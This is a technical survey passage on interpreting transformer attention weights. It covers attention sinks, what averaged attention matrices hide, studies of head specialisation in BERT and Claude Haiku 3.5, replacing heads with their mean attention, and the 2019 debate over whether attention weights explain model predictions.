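Dangal and Shakya's study of attention and distance shows how easily a sink can enter an average. They reported $\text{Attn}(d)$, the average weight on the token $d$ positions back, as a percentage drop from a distance of 5:

$$\text{Degradation}(d) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Attn}(d)}{\text{Attn}(5)}\right) \times 100\%$$

| Model | Distance 95 | Distance 100 |
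|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91% | 15% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 87% | −267% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81% | −157% |

A negative value means that the average weight was higher than at a distance of 5. The jump comes from the first token, which was sometimes exactly 100 positions before the sampled query. This would happen if the sampling scheme only included queries with at least 100 tokens before them. The first token would then be exactly 100 positions before the earliest of those queries and farther from the rest.

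GPT-2's average attention weight was about 0.0017 at a distance of 95 and 0.0156 at a distance of 100. If the first token typically received a weight of 0.5, it would have to be the target in only about 3% of the samples to cause the whole increase.

It is better to exclude the first token as a key at every distance, and report its weight separately, than to exclude the distance of 100, as Dangal and Shakya did. This keeps the valid pairs at a distance of 100. It also removes the sink from the averages in studies whose sampling scheme spreads it over many distances, where it would not show up as a single jump.

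Even then, the sink lowers the other weights because it takes a share of every row. If the sink took 60% of each row, the even share at a distance of 80 would fall from about 0.0043 to 0.0017, which is within the range that Dangal and Shakya measured. The low weights at long distances may therefore be due more to the sink than to distance.

### Keeping the sink, dropping it, or dropping heads

It is safest to give the sink its own column, separate from the word or class of the token at that position. Each row still sums to 1, and the column shows how much of the time the head may be inactive. Fu and colleagues score how active a head is as 1 minus its average sink weight. Models like gpt-oss have a learned sink term and no first-token sink, so the equivalent column is 1 minus the sum of the row's token weights.

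It helps if the sink falls on a start token instead of a word. Results from Barbero and colleagues' small models suggest that adding a start token is fairly safe for a model that did not always have one in training. The sink rate stayed at 65% and the loss hardly changed. Leaving out the start token is riskier for a model that always had one.

Many studies instead drop the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This gives the weights that the head would have if it could not attend to the sink and nothing else changed. But rescaling also amplifies noise. For example, if a row has 0.95 on the sink and 0.04 and 0.01 on two words, the rescaled weights are 0.80 and 0.20, which look like a strong preference for one word. If the small weights had been 0.03 and 0.02, the rescaled ones would be 0.60 and 0.40. Rescaling multiplies such differences by $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the weight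 on the sink, so here a change of 0.01 becomes a change of 0.20.

Rescaling each row before averaging also gives inactive positions the same weight as active ones. The table adds a second query, where the same head attends mostly to the second word.

| | Sink | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting query | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Active query | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Average with the sink kept | 0.525 | 0.065 | 0.41 |
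| Rescale each row, then average | – | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average, then rescale | – | 0.14 | 0.86 |

If each row is rescaled before averaging, the head seems to treat the two words almost equally. Averaging first describes the head much better, because the query that puts most of its attention on the sink then contributes little. A researcher who needs weights without the sink should therefore average first, rescale once at the end, and still report the sink's average weight.

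Dropping one sink may also leave another. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies models that process images and text and can have sinks in both. When the researchers removed a sink in the image, its attention went to the sink in the text rather than to the object in question. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same. Similarly, rescaling BERT's attention without the separator can leave most of the weight on the start marker or a full stop.

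The third option is to drop every head that mostly attends to a sink, but this can leave very few heads to study. At a threshold of 0.3, only about 1% of LLaMA3-8B's heads (roughly 10 of 1,024) would remain. At 0.8, about 3,500 of the 16,128 heads in the largest LLaMA 3.1 would remain. This option would also drop heads like Gemma's apostrophe head if their triggers were rare in the corpus. Yoo and colleagues' results show that some of the dropped heads could matter to the output.

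Dropping heads makes more sense for saving computation than for describing what heads attend to. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examines which sink heads a model can do without. It distinguishes this from removing the start token, which can do serious damage even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable. For a description, it is better to keep all the heads and sort them by sink weight. For heads near the top of that list, the researcher can look separately at the few positions where the sink's weight is low.

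## What an average shows and hides about a head

When the attention sink has its own column, the rest of a head's average matrix often shows what the head does. But many heads respond to the grammar or meaning of each text, and averaging can blur or hide this. The best-known evidence for specialised heads comes from scoring them one text at a time.

### Heads that follow grammar in BERT

Clark and colleagues tested whether BERT's heads link grammatically related words. They used Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank, with labels that connect each word to the word it depends on. In "ate the apple", "the" depends on "apple", and "apple" depends on "ate" as its direct object. They counted a head as correct for a word if it gave the most weight to the word paired with it in the labels, ignoring the separator and the start marker.

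Related words are often close together, so a head could score well just by attending to a neighbour. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, chosen to work best for that relation. For direct objects, the best distance was two words to the left, as in "ate the apple". The table lists the best head for each relation, and its last column shows the share of the rule's errors that the head avoids.

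| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed distance | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle to verb | "gave **up**" | 99.1% | 91.4% | 90% |
| Determiner to noun | "**the** dog" | 94.3% | 51.7% | 88% |
| Direct object to verb | "ate the **apple**" | 86.8% | 40.0% | 78% |
| Subject to verb | "**dogs** bark" | 58.5% | 45.5% | 24% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "**stock** market" | 70.4% | 70.2% | 1% |
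| All relations | | 34.5% | 26.3% | 11% |

The score of 70.4% for nouns that modify other nouns is barely higher than the 70.2% from always picking the next word. The score for direct objects is much stronger evidence that a head tracks grammar, because no fixed distance gets more than 40% of them right. Particles have the highest score, but a head that always attended to the previous word would get 91.4%. The actual score is 7.7 points higher, which is still informative because the head avoids nine tenths of that rule's errors.

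A head that barely beats the next-word rule on one relation may still respond to more than distance. Head 10 of layer 4 is the best head for nouns that modify nouns, where it barely beats the rule. It is also the best for passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold", where it scores 82.5% and the rule scores 40.5%. Testing it only on nouns that modify nouns would have made it look as if it only attends to the next word.

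No single head did well across all grammatical relations, and the best found the right word 34.5% of the time. A small classifier that combined the weights of all 144 heads with information about the words reached 77%, which suggests that different heads specialise in different relations.

Head 4 of layer 5 also linked different mentions of the same person or thing. For 65% of such mentions, it attended most to an earlier mention of the same thing. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A simple system of hand-written rules scored 69%.

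All these scores come from individual texts, and an averaged matrix would not reveal most of them. Suppose a head always put all its weight on the verb when the query was a direct object. The verb is two words to the left in only 40% of cases, so an average by distance, even one taken only over direct objects, would show a weight of 0.40 at that position. Averaging over all words would make the pattern fainter still, because most words are not direct objects. Averaging over labelled pairs, such as direct objects and their verbs, would show the pattern clearly, but a researcher would need to know in advance which pairs to examine.

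The accuracy scores are also limited, because they depend only on which word gets the most weight. If the separator gets 0.80 and the verb 0.10, the head is scored as correct as long as every other word gets less than 0.10. A head can therefore be very accurate while giving the correct words little weight, so the average weight on those words is worth reporting too.

### How a mean hides a mixture

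Suppose one head gives a word a weight of 0.90 in 5% of contexts and 0.01 in the rest. Its mean is

$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0545$$

Another head that gave the word a weight of 0.0545 in every context would have the same entry in its average matrix. That head would always draw a little information from the word. The occasional head gives the word almost no weight in most contexts and almost all of its weight in a few, so its mean is not close to any weight it gives.

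A real example is the Llama 2 7B head that is active on computer code but attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text. According to *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), removing this head has no effect on the model's performance in some contexts and causes a significant drop in others. In a corpus that is half code and half Wikipedia text, the head's average attention would not match its pattern on either.

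### What to report beside the mean

A few more numbers per cell are enough to tell the two imaginary heads apart.

| | Occasional head | Steady head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0545 | 0.0545 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.0545 |
| Share of contexts with a weight above 0.5 | 5% | 0% |

The standard deviation requires only one more running sum, of the squared weights, and the share of weights above a threshold requires one more count. The median is harder to compute in a single pass, but a histogram with a few dozen bins gives a good estimate.

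For a whole head, Vig and Belinkov proposed a measure called attention variability. It adds up how far each weight is from the head's average by position, $\bar A_{ij}$, and divides by twice the total weight. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) writes it for a causal model as

$$V = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \left|A_{ij}(x) - \bar A_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}(x)}$$

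A head that always attends to the previous token has a variability of 0. If a head instead puts all its weight on one of four tokens, each equally likely, its variability is 0.75. Vig and Belinkov used high values to identify heads that respond to a text's content. Low values are harder to interpret, because a head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens also scores 0.

Entropy separates these cases. For one row of weights $a$, it is $H(a) = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$. An even split over $e^{H}$ tokens would have the same entropy, so $e^{H}$ is 1 for the previous-token head and $n$ for an even split over $n$ tokens. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers that gave at most 10% of their weight to any single word. In the last layer, the start marker's rows had an average entropy of 3.89, equivalent to an even split over about 49 tokens.

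It matters whether one calculates entropy before or after averaging. If a head puts all its weight on a different one of four tokens each time, every row has an entropy of 0. The average row is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has an entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ and makes a sharply focused head look diffuse. The gap between the two entropies measures how much the average hides:

$$H(\bar a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_x H\big(a(x)\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(a(x)\,\|\,\bar a\big)$$

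Here $\bar a$ is the average row over $N$ texts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The gap is 0 for a head whose row never changes and 1.39 for the head in the example.

Researchers can't tell from these numbers what triggers a head's unusual behaviour, so they also need to read examples. Reading the texts with the highest weights is the quickest way to find a rare function, but it makes the function look more common than it is. For the occasional head, every top example would come from the 5% of contexts with a weight of 0.90. A random sample, or a few examples from each range of weights, gives a fairer picture.

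Some heads need less of this checking. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by how far they depart from their average attention between token types. Previous-token heads and heads that always attend to the query's own token were at the bottom, with almost no deviation, so the average describes them well. Induction heads were near the top, along with heads that move context-dependent information. They could not say what three of the top 20 heads do, even after looking at examples.

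### What closer inspection found in Claude Haiku 3.5

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built for exploring single heads. The tool lists a head's top tokens by mean attention and shows examples from a broad range of text, sorted by how strongly the head attends. The case studies cover heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including several that a researcher would have mislabelled by relying on an average or on a test of one narrow task.

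One early-layer head was already known to help the model keep track of line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from later to earlier parts of years and long words. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". When Luger and colleagues reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to a few dimensions, its behaviours on line breaks, years and long words formed separate clusters.

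In an average by distance, the years and the split words would both add weight at distance 1, and the head could look like an ordinary previous-token head. Merging tokens into words would move both behaviours onto the diagonal. Even the examples did not fully show which years the head responds to. Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

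Earlier research had found that another head picks the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to attend more generally to relevant content that the model was about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they had no description precise enough to test on every example.

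#### A head that favours the odd one out

The tokens with the highest mean attention in a third head were mostly places, with some people and teams. A few examples did not fit the natural label, "attends to places". The head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although he is best known for playing for the Nets.

Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention didn't depend on which city was foreign, this would happen about 20% of the time.

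The queries and keys explain the result. With the average over countries or cities subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. The head's input vectors for a country and its own cities are similar (0.17), so the head's learned matrices reverse the relationship. A table of average weights by word type could show this only if it had separate entries for matching and non-matching pairs.

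The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples had no odd one out, and some were not about places. The 98% therefore describes one part of what the head does, under conditions designed to isolate that part.

#### Information at an unrelated token

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having "a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The text had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues found that a head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to that name and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head was responding to this information, which did not fit with the mention of Ivory Coast.

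To check this, they changed the country in the query. With "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The weight on "a" therefore depended on whether the country matched the rest of the text.

An average by word type would combine this weight with those from thousands of ordinary uses of "a". More data would not fix this, because that head's attention weights do not contain the information about Zambia.

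### Replacing every matrix with its average

If a head's average matrix captured everything that mattered about its attention, the model would work as well with the average in place of the real weights. Hassid and colleagues tested this on the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They call their method PAPA, short for Probing Analysis for PLMs' (pretrained language models') Attention.

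For every new input, they replaced each head's attention matrix with its average by position, $C$, after masking the padding and rescaling the rows to sum to 1. The head's output at position $i$ is then $\sum_j C_{ij} v_j$. Only the attention weights are fixed. The value vectors $v_j$ still depend on the text, so the head still moves information between positions.

Hassid and colleagues froze the models' own parameters and trained a small classifier on the vectors from each model, once with the real attention weights and once with the averages. They then compared the scores on six tasks. Replacing every matrix lowered the scores by 8% on average, relative to the original models.

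They also tried replacing only the heads that relied least on their real matrices, which they identified by learning a weight for each head that mixed its real matrix with its average. Replacing half of the heads this way lowered the scores little or not at all in almost all cases, and sometimes raised them.

The results for the base version of RoBERTa depend a lot on the task. The table also includes a fixed matrix that favours nearby words and is the same for every head, and a matrix of zeros, which removes the heads' output.

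| Task | Real weights | Averages | Nearby words | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Find the names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
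| Label the parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The zeros column serves as a baseline here, as the fixed-distance rule did for BERT's grammar heads. With no attention, the model still scores 0.80 on film reviews, partly because the classifier can combine the vectors of all the words itself. A drop from 0.91 to 0.87 is therefore over a third of the 0.11 that attention adds on this task, even though it is small on a scale from 0 to 1.

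Measured this way, the averages recover 0.32 of the 0.35 that attention adds when the task is to find names, but only 0.03 of 0.12 when it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The second task may depend on comparing particular words in the two sentences, and the positions of those words change from one input to the next.

The overall 8% figure also hides a large loss on judging grammar. Hassid and colleagues put the largest drop at 20%, but the grammar score fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a relative drop of 34%. The 20% limit makes more sense as a difference in points, since this drop is 16 points.

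Models with better original scores lost more when averages replaced their attention. Hassid and colleagues suggest that better use of attention may be part of why these models score better. The trend is clear, but it comes from six models in three families, which also differ in training.

Performance fell more on predicting hidden words, the task these models were trained on, than on the six other tasks. The log of the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1 to 1.5 in the base models. If these are natural logs, perplexity became roughly 3 to 4.5 times as high. Hassid and colleagues think the models had become too specialised in this task to adapt. As evidence, they point to ELECTRA, a similar model with a different training task, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting hidden words, with a log perplexity of 3.51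 compared with about 2, so it had less performance to lose. Its smaller drop also fits their own finding that weaker models' performance falls less.

PAPA is good evidence that averages by position preserve much of what these models need for simple classification, but weak evidence about any single head. A head that links direct objects to their verbs must lose most of its function when a fixed matrix replaces its attention, because the verb is sometimes two words away and sometimes five. The overall score may still barely change if the task does not need that head or if other heads supply the same information. The results also do not show that attention is unimportant, since the averages still mix information between words and models usually do better with them than with zeros.

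### Averages in generative models

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, ran a similar test on models with a causal mask. They begin with a reason to use the mean. For any fixed matrix $P$, the expected squared error in a head's attention weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A - P\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|A - \bar A\|^2 + \|P - \bar A\|^2$$

where $\bar A$ is the head's average matrix and $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. The last term is zero when $P = \bar A$, so no other fixed matrix has a smaller error. The remaining error is the variance of the weights, which makes variance a natural measure of how badly an average fits a head.

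In a small model with 144 heads, Li and colleagues replaced each of the 36 lowest-variance heads with a compact approximation of its average. This raised perplexity by 8.2% when done after training, but raised final perplexity by only about 0.8% when done halfway through training, because the rest of the model had time to adapt.

They also replaced heads in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, without any further training. Accuracy on five tasks fell by an average of 0.4 points with 10% of the heads replaced, 1.8 points with 20% and 4.8 points with 30%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it fell from 84.5% to 73.1% with 30% replaced. This is worse than in PAPA, where half of the heads were replaceable, but the comparison is unfair because PAPA trained its classifier after the replacement, and that training could compensate for the change.

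The choice of heads made a large difference. When Li and colleagues ranked Qwen's heads by average KL divergence from the mean instead of by variance, accuracy fell by 3.3, 12.1 and 12.4 points. KL divergence describes how much an average hides, but variance better identified the heads that could work without their real weights. This is probably because variance favours heads that spread their weight thinly, whose weights can change a lot in relative terms but little in absolute terms. In the small models, the selected heads were unusually diffuse. They gave almost no weight to the first token and 19% to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% to those 64 tokens for other heads in the same layers.

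Some of these heads may tolerate averaging because they contribute little. In another set of runs, with the change made later in training, perplexity was 22.56 with ordinary attention, 22.92 with 25% of the heads fixed to their averages and 23.02 with the same heads removed. Fixing the heads to their averages was only slightly better than removing them.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) found something similar in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, using a different kind of replacement. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention matrix from the text. Unlike an average, a program can use the words in the text, for example to link a verb to its subject. When such programs replaced 25% of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average.

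In TinyLlama, however, deleting the heads was no worse than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Hayes and colleagues think most of these heads were attention sinks that the model barely needed. Giving heads programs written for a different type of head was worse than deleting them, and raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. So a good match between a head and its description is stronger evidence if using the wrong description and deleting the head both harm the model.

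Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained models of about 500 million parameters from the start with attention weights that were the same for every text. These models kept over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on seven language tasks, but that figure makes them look better than they are, because random guessing already scores 39.9%. Models that could adapt their attention weights to the words did about 2 points better than these at predicting the last word of a passage.

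*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of the limits of fixed attention. They trained models with fixed random attention matrices. These models scored 92.6% on judging whether reviews were positive, compared with 90.6% for a standard model. They also gave the models a list of up to 30 pairs of symbols, followed by the first symbol of one pair, and asked for its partner. The standard model was right 100% of the time, and the model with fixed attention was right 11% of the time.

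In that task, the information the model needs is in a different place in every list, so no fixed matrix can point to it. A third model also had random query and key matrices that never changed in training, but it computed its attention weights from the text and scored 97%. Induction heads do this kind of lookup, and the average matrix of an induction head has the same problem as the fixed matrices. It shows where the matching tokens happened to be in the corpus, but not that the head attends to them because they match.

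## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Many researchers read attention weights as explanations of individual predictions. If "waste" gets the highest weight in a film review that a model labels negative, they take "waste" to be the reason for the label. Two papers from 2019 tested this reading and found it unreliable, and a third argued that some of the tests were unfair. All three studied recurrent networks, an older design, with only one or two attention layers, and only some of their results apply to transformers.

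### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. People often confuse the two. The word "waste" is a plausible reason for a negative label because a person would pick it too, but the model may not have relied on it.

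Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of explanations that are useful to people but not faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of the explanations.

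They also argue that it is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to delete words and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures of this kind. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation picks out:

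$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Suppose a model is 95% sure that a review is positive. If deleting the highlighted words lowers this to 40%, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the highlighted words alone give 90%, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

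Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for the right answer, so it also measures plausibility. The table compares attention with three other ways to rank tokens, using two of the datasets. The gradient method ranks tokens by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token's vector. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results.

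| Ranking | Reviews: match with people | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | Reading test: match with people | Reading test: comprehensiveness | Reading test: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
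| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention matched the human markings best on five of the seven datasets, but it scored lower on comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven. On the reading test, deleting the most attended tokens had barely more effect than deleting random ones. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

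Attention did better on the sufficiency scores, beating gradients on five of the seven datasets, though usually by a small margin. The words with the highest attention were often enough to support the prediction, but the rest of the text was also enough.

LIME's lead comes partly from how the test works, because LIME is fitted to altered copies of the text and these measures score it on altered copies. Deleting words also produces texts unlike anything in the model's training, so a drop in probability may come from the unfamiliar text rather than the missing word. The weights in this experiment came from a separate attention layer on top of the rest of the model. For the two datasets in the table, the rest of the model included BERT, but the weights are not those of BERT's own heads.

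### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, started the dispute. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. One attention layer then gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier uses only the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no task, the predicted probability is

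$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t c_t\Big), \qquad c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each word in effect casts a vote $c_t$, and attention sets how much the vote counts.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

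#### Agreement with other measures

For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One used gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other used leave-one-out, which means deleting one word, running the model again and recording the change in output. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

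| Dataset and class | Gradients, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences), negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (full film reviews), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey), baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes (hospital records), positive | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

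A value of 0.40 means that attention and gradients rank about 70% of word pairs in the same order. For the baseball posts, a value of 0.08 means they agree on 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The averaging model in the last column has no recurrent part, so each $h_t$ depends only on its own word. Its higher values are partly a matter of algebra. With the weights fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is

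$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t} = \hat y(1-\hat y)\,\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t} \;\;\text{(averaging)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t} = \hat y(1-\hat y)\sum_s \alpha_s\,\frac{\partial c_s}{\partial x_t} \;\;\text{(LSTM)}$$

In the averaging model, a word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor, so the two are bound to be related. In the LSTM, a word also affects the vectors at other positions, so the weights at all those positions enter its gradient. Leave-one-out has no such built-in factor, but its correlations with attention were also higher in the averaging model than in the LSTM, by about 0.375 on average. This is good evidence that the recurrent encoder weakens the link between weights and words by spreading each word's information over many positions.

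Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is mostly noise, which could lower $\tau$ for reasons unrelated to attention. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. Attention may still pick out the few most important words and rank only the others badly.

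#### Alternative attention weights

Jain and Wallace tested the second expectation by changing only the attention weights and keeping the word vectors fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even when most of the attention had originally been on one word.

They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The measure of difference was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD:

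$$\mathrm{JSD}(a, b) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(a+b)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found alternative weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to this maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

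The exception was patients whom the model identified as diabetic. Shuffling the attention weights for their records often changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same result. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are near-certain signs of diabetes, so a model that puts little weight on them loses that evidence.

### How much attention can go before a decision changes

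Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, which required the weights to rank by importance the vectors that the attention layer receives, rather than the original words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. The data were product, business and film reviews, and questions to sort by topic, with five or ten classes.

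One of their designs has two levels of attention, first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. They erased the most attended sentence and, separately, a random other one. In 84–90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class. In another 8–12%, only erasing the most attended sentence did. Erasing the most attended sentence therefore changed the prediction more often than erasing a random one, but the model usually kept its prediction without it, even though the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences.

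Redundancy explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. If the ranking is good, the class should change after few erasures. Comparing rankings on the same text removes the effect of redundancy.

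Ranking by attention usually took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking by gradients with respect to the attention weights often took fewer still. In every model with an encoder (a part that mixes information between words before attention), the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. For models that attended directly to hundreds of words, every ranking often needed so many erasures that the explanation would be of little use to a reader, even if correct. In several cases, the median or lower quartile for erasures was all or nearly all of the items.

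The result depended heavily on the encoder. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes each word only with its two nearest neighbours on either side, decisions changed after far fewer erasures. With no encoder, it took even fewer, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's comparison of the LSTM with the averaging model, which used a different test and different data.

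### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized how Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had instead picked new weights for each text separately, without using those parameters to compute them.

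Other attention weights that give the same prediction almost certainly exist. Suppose three words have scores of 3, 1 and −1, and the prediction depends on the sum of the scores weighted by attention. Putting all the attention on the second word gives a sum of 1, and so does splitting it evenly between the first and third, so the predicted probability is 0.73 in both cases. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. To keep the prediction the same, the weights only have to add up to 1 and give the same weighted sum of scores. These two conditions leave 177 independent ways to change the weights.

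Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore wanted alternative attention weights to come from a complete trained model that computes them for every text. They also wanted to know how much weights vary between ordinary models, and whether the original model needed its attention layer.

#### Even weights and random seeds

To answer the last question, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models in which every word had the same weight. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found and have a maximum of 1. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case.

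Jain and Wallace's most striking correlations, 0.08 and 0.05, come from 20 Newsgroups, where the model could do almost as well without learned attention. On the four datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter kept, the correlations were modest but far from zero, at 0.37–0.47 with gradients and 0.30–0.44 with leave-one-out.

Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. The weights were similar each time on SST but differed a great deal for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those patients are therefore less surprising, since ordinary retraining also produces them. But this hardly defends attention as an explanation, because if two equally good models highlight different words for the same patient, a doctor who sees only one model could easily give its highlights too much meaning.

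#### The diagnostic test

Wiegreffe and Pinter also built a simple model that processes each word without access to its neighbours and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. If the LSTM's attention weights mark useful words, they should help this model too.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDb | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
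| LSTM, even weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple model, even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
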